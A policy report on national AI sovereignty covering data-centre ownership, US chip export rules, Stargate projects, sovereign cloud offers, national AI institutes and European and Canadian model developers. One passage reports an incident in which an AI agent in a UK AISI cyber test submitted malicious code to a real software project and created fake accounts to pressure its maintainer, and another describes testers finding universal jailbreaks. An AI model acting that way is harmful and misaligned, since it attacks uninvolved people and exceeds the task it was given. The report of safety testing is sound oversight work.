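The EU hosts more of these regions than the United States, but foreign companies run at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions. If sovereignty requires both a data centre on home soil and a domestic operator, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. If it also requires a domestic chip supplier, only the United States and China do, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which draws on the Oxford work.

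These figures count regions, not chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. They also leave out smaller local cloud companies and state-owned supercomputers.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, searched for data centre projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion, and used investment as a rough measure of size. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value and 56% of the value of AI projects. Projects operated by domestic companies made up 11% of the total value. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs.

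Richardson and colleagues combined this result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the rest, the US government could claim legal authority over about 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). That may be too high, because Chinese projects are probably missing from the data. It may also be too low, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the projects by value, and American companies ran about 75% of those with a known operator. The data ends in 2024, before the largest recent projects.

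### American chip rules from January 2025 to November 2026

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with different terms for three groups of countries. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could have bought chips fairly freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could have bought almost none. All other countries, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, would each have faced a basic limit on total imports equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, though companies and governments could have qualified for more.

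Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of this "diffusion rule". Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). BIS formally withdrew the rule only 18 months later. In the meantime, the US government separately negotiated large sales to the Gulf states, and in January 2026 it set terms for selling some chips to China.

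The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two new licence requirements.

Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if they know that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is. BIS exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

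The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure combines a chip's peak speed with the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold, roughly a seventh of Isambard's chip count. A company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between several sites that operate as one.

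The other requirement covers most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller files certain reports. A Singaporean cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that Amazon can bring to Singapore without one. This makes it easier for these countries to host data centres run by American companies than ones run by their own.

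### What a buyer must promise and what Washington can withdraw

A British or German company can still buy advanced chips without a licence if it does not plan to serve large Chinese customers. It must also check who its customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly. Sellers must make similar checks, so they will probably write both conditions into their contracts.

The buyer must keep to these conditions after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Manchester starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its operator needs an American licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Operators that served such customers before the rule took effect have 90 days to get a licence, or they face restrictions on future purchases.

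Commerce can also end a country's freedom to buy without a licence. The Commerce Secretary may add a country to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS published the November rule three days before it took effect and invited comments only afterwards. If Britain were added to the list as quickly, a British company waiting for chips might need a licence to receive them. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or less favourable treatment under American export rules, and BIS could blacklist their companies.

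These powers don't let American officials remove chips from a British building. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches, and the November rule doesn't disable installed chips. But a government that lost access to new chips would struggle to replace broken parts.

A domestic owner therefore solves only part of the problem. Japan's Noetra, which develops AI for robots and industry, plans a computer with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that it will remain exposed to American jurisdiction. Brookings warns that Washington could attach conditions to chip licences or tighten the terms of cloud contracts if middle powers tried to build independent capacity together.

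### Stargate UAE

The governments of the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE.

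An Emirati company owns the site, but Emiratis may not use it as they like. The campus's computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments also agreed to strengthen checks on customers.

The UAE's share of the chips is clearer than its share of the computing time. The agreement allowed the country to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the country's advanced chips. But according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), some American officials thought Washington had conceded too much, because the plan had at one point been for only about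 100,000 chips a year.

In return for this access, the UAE promised the US government and American companies that it would cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* puts the UAE's total investment commitment in the United States at $1.4 trillion over ten years.

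The US released Nvidia chips to the UAE in stages. It issued the first licences in October 2025, only after the UAE had made concrete plans for matching investment, according to The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025). These licences covered American companies' data centres in the UAE but excluded G42. In November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approval required G42 to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). American companies also had to accept conditions, and Microsoft's president called those on its UAE licences "very strict".

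By 8 December 2026, G42's data-centre company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to test the facility, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity and 4% of the whole campus's.

Building at home also exposed the project to war. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces then named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country and are considering air defences and underground buildings.

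The deal gave the UAE substantial computing power. G42's first approval alone was for more than six times as many chips as Isambard has, and each of them is much faster than Isambard's. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models. But if those are American models hosted as a service, an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could cut off access, even though the computers are in Abu Dhabi. The UAE also gave up Chinese suppliers, which made American ones harder to replace.

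### Stargate UK

In September 2025 OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale announced a much smaller project, Stargate UK. Nscale was to provide the computers, at sites including Cobalt Park near Newcastle. OpenAI would consider renting up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later.

OpenAI wanted to run its models in Britain for customers who care which country's law applies, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. The announcement reserved no fixed share of the capacity for the British government. In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, citing energy costs and regulation.

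Stargate UK would have had a domestic operator, Nscale, whereas Stargate UAE has none. If the US government had ordered OpenAI to stop serving British users, Nscale could still have rented the chips to someone running an open-weight model. But the project depended on a single American customer, OpenAI, which had agreed only to explore renting the chips and could withdraw without breaking a firm commitment. A government that wants to rely on such a site would be safer if it signed its own contract for part of the capacity before construction starts.

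### American orders and data held abroad

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with a warrant or similar order can require an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, even if the server is in London. The company can challenge an order that conflicts with the law of certain countries, including Britain, but it may not be allowed to tell the customer about the order. A separate surveillance law lets American intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American providers.

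A Microsoft executive admitted under oath to the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French permission. Chinese companies raise a similar concern, because China has passed laws that require them to hand over data they hold abroad.

These laws let investigators obtain data but not stop a service. To stop one, a government can impose sanctions, which forbid companies under its authority to serve named people or organisations. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although Indian law did not require this. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

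American export rules could also let Washington restrict who uses data centres abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long held that remote access, including renting computing power, is not an export. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centres abroad could therefore serve Chinese customers who could not have bought the same chips. The November rule narrows this exemption. It does not stop a British ministry from renting chips, but BIS could use it as a model for restricting other groups of customers.

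### What "sovereign cloud" offers change

Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to customers who worry about orders from foreign governments. The simplest kind keeps data in a chosen country and lets the customer hold the encryption keys. If American investigators demand the stored files, the provider can hand over only encrypted data. This works less well for AI, because a model normally has to process readable text, which can be exposed in the computer's memory while the model runs.

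A provider can also set up a separate local company. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own German management and staff who live in the EU. That makes routine access from the United States harder, but Amazon still owns the company.

In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which sells Microsoft's cloud software from French data centres. An American order would not go directly to Bleu, so the service could probably keep running. But Microsoft might have to stop sending updates, and cloud software soon becomes unsafe without security fixes. Some suppliers offer systems that customers can run entirely offline. These are the hardest to switch off remotely, though they also eventually need updates and new chips.

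Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined services from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that these services can increase domestic control over computers, data and local versions of models, but often leave the customer dependent on the supplier in a different way. According to CIO Dive's summary of the study, moving to AMD or Intel would be expensive for customers who build on Nvidia's sovereign products, and OpenAI's offer may improve local access to frontier models without giving the customer more control over the underlying systems.

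A buyer needs to ask what would happen if the foreign supplier stopped cooperating. The EU's draft Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to standardise the answers with four tiers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. Each tier has different requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the work is. The tiers could stop suppliers from calling a service sovereign merely because its servers are in Europe, but they won't create a European alternative to foreign chips.

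### Who could stop a British ministry's model?

Suppose a British ministry uses a downloaded open-weight model to summarise case files. It runs the model on Nvidia chips in a London data centre that an American cloud company owns and operates. British agencies already accept this kind of dependence. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, even the intelligence services GCHQ and MI5 reportedly store secrets on Amazon's platform.

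| Who might act | What they could do | How soon the ministry would notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's developer | Stop publishing new versions | Months later, as the model becomes outdated |
| The cloud company | Close the ministry's account | Within minutes, unless the contract requires notice |
| The US government, through the cloud company | Order it to stop serving the ministry | Within hours or days |
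| The US government, through chip exports | Block new chips and spare parts | After months or years |

The greatest danger is that the US government orders the cloud company to cut off service, which its staff could do remotely from Seattle by disabling the account. The company would probably comply before contesting the order, as Anthropic did in June. No current export rule forbids the company to serve a British ministry, so the US government would need to write a new one or use sanctions, which require the president to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat.

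There is no well-known case of the United States cutting off an allied ministry's cloud services, and doing so would give every other foreign government a reason to leave American clouds. Perhaps the closest example involves the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. *Locked in*, a November 2026 report from the British think tank IPPR, nonetheless calls it a "realistic possibility" that someone will cut off critical British systems.

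British authority over the building would be of limited help. A judge could order the company to restore the service, but the company would then face contradictory orders from two governments. Ministers might use emergency powers to take over the site and its chips, but the software that runs the data centre might depend on passwords and systems in the United States. Engineers might then have to erase the machines and set them up again, which could take weeks.

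Moving the model elsewhere would probably be faster, provided the ministry had kept its own copy of the weights. Even Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would take only about 40 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection. The ministry would also need copies of its case files and of any changes it had made to the model. Finding available chips is the hard part. If the ministry had reserved some with another operator and rehearsed the move, it could be working again the same day. Without a reservation, it might wait months or have to ask for time on Isambard.

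If the ministry used a British-owned data centre from the start, Washington could not simply order the operator to close the account. It could still threaten to stop the operator from buying American chips, and a company that needed thousands more to grow might give in. The government could refuse more easily if it owned the data centre, because ministers could decide to keep the model running and accept the loss of new chips. The ministry's summaries would then continue, and the government would have perhaps a few years to find other chips or persuade Washington to change its mind.

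## What can national research institutes do that companies will not?

A government that can keep a model running on its own machines still needs people who can judge whether the model is safe, adapt it and perhaps build another. Companies do this work only when it is profitable. They test their own models, but they have a financial stake in the results. They have little reason to train researchers who may leave for a rival, and they rarely publish their training data, partly because doing so could expose them to copyright claims.

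Several governments fund institutes to do what companies leave out.

| Institute | Main job | Public money | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain | Testing frontier models | About £66 million a year | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii, Canada | Training researchers | C$60 million from the federal AI strategy's second phase, plus provincial money | Over 1,000 students and researchers at Mila alone |
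| Swiss AI Initiative | Building open models | 20 million Swiss francs over four years, plus time on a public supercomputer | Over 800 researchers, mostly on university payrolls |
| Alan Turing Institute, Britain | Data science and AI in general | £100 million core grant over five years from 2024 | About 440 staff in 2025 |

The amounts are only roughly comparable. The Canadian figure leaves out the research chairs, for example, and the Turing Institute also earns money from contracts.

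### How the AI Security Institute tests a model

AISI grew out of the taskforce that Ian Hogarth chaired in 2023. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, says its job is to examine and test new types of AI so that the state understands what each one can do. The institute took its present name in February 2025.

Before releasing a model, the developer lets AISI use it over the internet, often with some safety filters switched off. Staff give the model a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and repeat the test many times. They then tell the developer what they found so that it can fix weaknesses before the release. AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities this way, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

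The labs run similar tests, but AISI has no model to sell and can set the same tasks for competing companies' models. It can also show whether the industry as a whole is improving. Computer Weekly reported that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats a model's safety rules on almost any subject. Several model generations later, they needed hours, though they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

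AISI's safeguards failed in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that staff ran 122 times, using several models with open internet access. In 10 runs, the agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Nine of these runs came from Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute published an account a week later. It no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

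### How AISI gained early access and lost it

AISI's access began as a political promise in June 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would open their models to Britain early for safety research. But Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed any testing before a release. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release, although no law required the companies to agree.

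In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations only. It was the first model Anthropic had released without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra that week.

The likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it the next day. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're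 American companies". The official said this was already the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it hadn't stopped OpenAI from sharing Astra three weeks earlier, although American testers may have seen that model first.

The newest models at issue were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. All three had gone on sale on 22 September, so AISI could have used them like any other customer. But it stood to lose the chance to find problems before criminals had the same model, and probably also access to versions with fewer safety filters.

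The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the restriction, and the British government confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the Telegraph's account also covered Google DeepMind. If that is right, the restriction had extended to a lab headquartered in London.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic's strongest model, the interruption had already lasted more than five weeks. On 2 December AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its pre-deployment testing. 凤凰网 reported that one of the models tested was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic was sharing unreleased models with AISI again.

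*UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was "very confident" that the testing would continue. But he added that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Why was the access worth restoring?

Neither government has explained in detail why the White House relented. Narayan had lobbied privately for the change, and he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Britain may simply have asked when the Trump administration was becoming more interested in safety generally. Two days before the Telegraph's report, the administration's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s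 testing of AI models* (2026).

The quality of AISI's work probably also helped, though this is an inference. The labs get skilled testing from a body that doesn't compete with them. After the July incident, Anthropic did its own study of how Mythos 5 had behaved and published it on the same day as AISI's. The company evidently thought the British tests had produced evidence about its model that was worth months of work.

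American officials benefit too. AISI's American counterpart uses Inspect, the free testing software that AISI wrote, and the two bodies tested Kimi K3 together in July. Without early access, AISI would have less to contribute to such work and would be less useful as a second opinion if American testers missed something.

By comparison, the EU's cybersecurity agency waited three months for access to Mythos 5 after Anthropic promised it in June 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, which the agency could not use. The agency wanted the model mainly to find flaws in its own side's systems, so Anthropic had less to gain from hurrying. But the US export order caused part of the delay, and two cases are weak evidence.

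The July incident could equally have counted against AISI, since its agents had attacked outsiders from a British government system. No public evidence connects the incident to Anthropic's decision in September, and the White House request is a simpler explanation. Still, AISI is in an awkward position because it has to publish unflattering findings about companies that can stop cooperating whenever they like.

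### Training researchers in Canada

Canada's three institutes were built around professors who were already there. Amii began in Edmonton in 2002 with money from Alberta. Mila grew from Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal. The Vector Institute opened in Toronto in 2017 with Geoffrey Hinton as chief scientific adviser. It had C$50 million from Ontario and pledges of about C$80 million from companies.

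Canada's national AI institutes are something between a university department and a business association. Professors keep their university posts, and many hold federally funded research chairs created to keep them in Canada. Students get supervisors, computing time and a large group of colleagues. Companies pay to take part, send staff on courses and meet graduates they might hire. One of the institutes, Vector, offers scholarships of C$17,500 to master's students in AI, and Ontario set it a target of helping the province's universities produce 1,000 AI master's graduates a year.

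A single company wouldn't pay to train researchers, because most of the graduates would end up working for other employers. A province loses nothing if those employers are nearby.

The institutes have been better at training people than at keeping the profits from their work. The patent lawyer Jim Hinton traced the patents of researchers linked to the federal strategy and found that foreign companies, many of them large American ones, owned roughly three-quarters, while Canadian companies owned about 7%. Many of those researchers also worked part-time for a foreign lab. This arrangement kept professors teaching in Canada, but the lab normally owns what its staff invent.

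Patents are an imperfect measure, because much of the value in AI comes from skills and unpatented code. But the failure of Element AI supports the same conclusion, since the company had plenty of Mila's talent nearby. A training institute supplies people, but it can't make domestic companies able to employ them.

As with the research chairs, there is no good estimate of what would have happened without the money. A fair test would follow the students the institutes accepted and similar students they narrowly rejected, and compare where the two groups worked ten years later.

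### Apertus, a model with its training data on show

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released the Apertus model with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Besides the weights, they published the training code, intermediate versions and instructions for rebuilding the training data.

The team collected that data under unusually strict rules. If a website's owner had asked AI companies not to crawl the site, the team removed its pages, including copies from before the request. It also changed the training method to make the model less likely to memorise and repeat long passages. About 40% of the text is in languages other than English. The data covers more than 1,000 languages in all, including Romansh and Swiss German, which few companies would find worth the effort.

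This goes some way towards answering the worry that downloaded weights may hide a bias or a backdoor. An outsider can check what went into Apertus, although nobody can read it all. The larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, its training took:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a little under a third of the estimate for GPT-4, and about one-eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Britain's Isambard-AI could have done it in about five weeks. The final training run used about six million chip-hours, which would cost around £12 million to rent at £2 an hour, though the team used a public machine called Alps and did not pay that price.

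In the developers' own tests, Apertus came close to Llama 3.1, an open model of similar size that Meta had released 14 months earlier. It was weaker at mathematics and programming than the best open models of the time and, unlike them, could not work through a problem at length before answering. By late 2026, the leading open-weight models were far larger and better.

So if a bank lost access to an American model, Apertus would be a poor replacement except for simpler work such as translation or sorting documents. The telecoms company Swisscom offers it to business customers who want their data to stay in Switzerland, but there is no good public evidence of how many use it. A more certain benefit is that dozens of people in Switzerland now know how to train a large model from scratch, and anyone else can study how they did it.

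### The Alan Turing Institute's unclear purpose

The British government announced the Alan Turing Institute in 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind. Five universities and a state research council founded it in 2015 as a national centre for data science. Its remit expanded to include AI in 2017, and more universities joined soon afterwards.

The Alan Turing Institute took on work across most of data science and AI. Its researchers have helped to build a weather model that runs on a desktop computer, tested AI for air traffic control and worked with the intelligence services. Each project may have been worthwhile, but nobody had told the institute which results mattered most. Many of the people were university staff on part-time loan, and their universities competed with one another and with the institute for grants.

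Critics of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, focused on how little it had done on large language models before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argued in a 2023 report that the Turing had failed to keep the country at the leading edge. That year ministers set up their frontier AI taskforce inside government rather than at the Turing, which suggests that they had doubts too. A review for the Turing's main public funder then called for changes to the institute's governance and leadership.

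The Turing responded with a strategy it called Turing 2.0, which focused on health, the environment, and defence and security. It also began cutting jobs and closing or handing over projects. In December 2024, more than 90 staff signed a letter expressing no confidence in its leaders.

The government wanted the Turing to narrow its focus further. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr, asking that the institute put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first and have executives with the background to lead that change. He warned that ministers could review its long-term funding the following year.

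The institute largely agreed. It promised to expand its defence and security work and to continue its health and environment work where this served government priorities. In August, some of its staff complained to the charity regulator that the threat to funding could cause the institute to collapse, and accused its leaders of misusing public money. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her resignation in September.

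Kyle's demand gave the Turing a clearer customer, but it may not have solved the problem. Defence is itself a broad field, and other state bodies already work on AI for the military. Researchers who had come to study hospital waiting lists could not switch to drones in a few months, and many wouldn't have wanted to. Ministers had also funded the institute's broad remit for ten years before objecting to it.

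### Pay, computing, mission and legal powers

AISI kept the civil service pay scales but added a "technical talent allowance". In 2025 its most senior advertised technical posts offered a basic salary of about £69,000 and an allowance of about £76,000. That is still far less than OpenAI pays in London, but AISI has hired from the leading labs. In 2024 it appointed Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, as chief technology officer. Its technical team had just passed 30 researchers that year, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*.

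Researchers are probably drawn to AISI partly by the chance to examine models that almost no one else outside the labs can see. If so, AISI's access and its staff depend on each other, and it might have lost staff as well as access to models if the suspension in September had lasted longer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, names voluntary cooperation and access to talent as the two things that have made AISI's work possible.

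How much computing power an institute needs depends on its job. The Swiss team could not have trained Apertus without the Alps supercomputer. AISI has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers, which it can use for safety experiments and for testing open-weight models. Those machines don't help it test an unreleased Claude or GPT model, because the developer keeps the weights and runs the model itself.

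AISI's narrow mission has given it an advantage over the Turing. Everyone in government knows what to ask it, and its warnings carry weight. On 29 November its directors sent the prime minister a warning, published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to BriefTea's *Burnham pushes 2027 AI safety deal after DWP cyber attack*, they told him that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. The letter made news abroad, and *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) described its senders to Danish readers as among those who know most about AI safety.

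AISI's success has led to proposals that it do more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to rely less on early access, help build a British industry of private AI testers and lead research on neglected safety problems. They recognise that it could overstretch its technical staff, and advise it not to fund research or run the government's own use of AI. Helping British testing firms grow would still be a different job from finding out what a model can do, and the Turing took on its long list of projects through similarly reasonable steps.

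AISI's most obvious limitation is its lack of legal powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of any power to demand access to models or stop a release, and the lack of compulsory incident reporting. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes this, because companies and foreign governments trust AISI as a technical body. A lab might well hesitate to explain a model's weaknesses to a regulator that could fine it for them.

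Parliament could avoid that problem by giving AISI a right to test models and leaving penalties to another body. The law would be easiest to enforce against Google DeepMind, because it is based in London. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the law would probably have to make testing a condition of selling in Britain, and either company could respond by releasing its models there late or not at all.

Such a law would have helped in September 2026 because the White House had only made a request, and Anthropic could have replied that British law gave it no choice. But if Washington had issued an export order like the one in June, Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed it and kept the model out of Britain.

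## Could national champions or a group of countries build a frontier model?

A country that built its own frontier model would not need an American company's permission to use or test it. No middle power has built one, though several governments are backing domestic developers. The best result so far is Large 4, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral released in October 2026. It scores less than half as high as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a broad index of ability.

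### Mistral and Large 4

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, nearly doubling its valuation to more than €21 billion, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the investors. Samsung led the round and ASML led the previous one, so two companies the AI chip industry depends on now own part of Mistral. Public investors include the French state bank Bpifrance, Luxembourg, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, a privately managed European Commission initiative. Nvidia and several American investment firms also own shares.

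The French state is also a customer of Mistral. On 16 June 2026, four days after the American order against Anthropic, it began giving approved AI tools to all its officials. It forbids them to use ChatGPT and requires a French model instead, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026). Numspot, a cloud company that a state-owned bank helped to found, is offering Mistral's models to public bodies, as LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026) reports. These customers give Mistral income, but if officials have to use worse models than they would have chosen, they will do slower or poorer work for taxpayers.

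Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'*. If each chip is two and a half times as fast as one of Isambard's and achieves 40% of its peak, 60 days of training comes to:

4,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

That is about what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released three and a half years earlier, and a twenty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

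Coding is the strongest area for Mistral's Large 4. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 at 40%. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). In 78% of the blind comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's.

Mistral's Large 4 did less well on general ability. Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026) reports that it scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind the leading Chinese open models. Opus 5.5 scored 58. An earlier preview of Large 4 had scored 38, but Artificial Analysis then changed the index so that most of its tests are private or have secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that a dozen open models lost 12 to 16 points while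 Opus 5.5 lost none. Some open models may have been fitted too closely to the public tests, so their earlier scores may have understated how far behind they were.

Large 4 is still useful as a fallback. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a compressed version runs on four recent Nvidia chips. A ministry could therefore afford to run several copies, and it would avoid depending on a Chinese developer. But the licence requires any company that offers the model as a service to make a separate agreement with Mistral, so a domestic cloud company would need one before it could serve hospitals.

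Mistral's finances depend partly on the United States. Microsoft has agreed to a deal worth several billion dollars to use some of the computing capacity Mistral is building in Europe, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The money helps Mistral build more data centres, but Mistral can't train its own models on the chips Microsoft is using.

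### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Toronto's Cohere sells models that companies and governments can run on their own computers. Its Command A model, released in March 2025, needed only two chips to run. In Cohere's own tests, it roughly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier. That was a good result for such a small model, but Cohere was competing more on cost and privacy than on ability.

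In September 2026 Cohere agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German developer. The merged company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). Regulators had not yet approved the deal when the companies announced it.

Aleph Alpha was once Germany's hope for a national champion. In 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding, much of it in research grants and promised orders. Its revenue that year was under €1 million, and it later moved from frontier models to software that helps organisations use AI, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha gives Cohere a German base and a rich backer, the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Schwarz is investing €500 million and building a German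 data centre for 100,000 AI chips.

Canada's government is among the backers of Cohere's latest funding round, which aims to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, according to *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026). In 2024 the government promised up to C$240 million to help Cohere pay for computing power. The valuation is about 100 times Cohere's annual recurring revenue of $240 million, so investors are betting on very fast growth. Some of that growth may come from governments that want an alternative to American suppliers, even a less capable one.

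### Contests in South Korea and India

South Korea made its companies compete for state support. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, the game company NC and the start-up Upstage. It offered them chips, data and help with recruiting, and set a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It planned to review the teams every six months and eventually keep only two.

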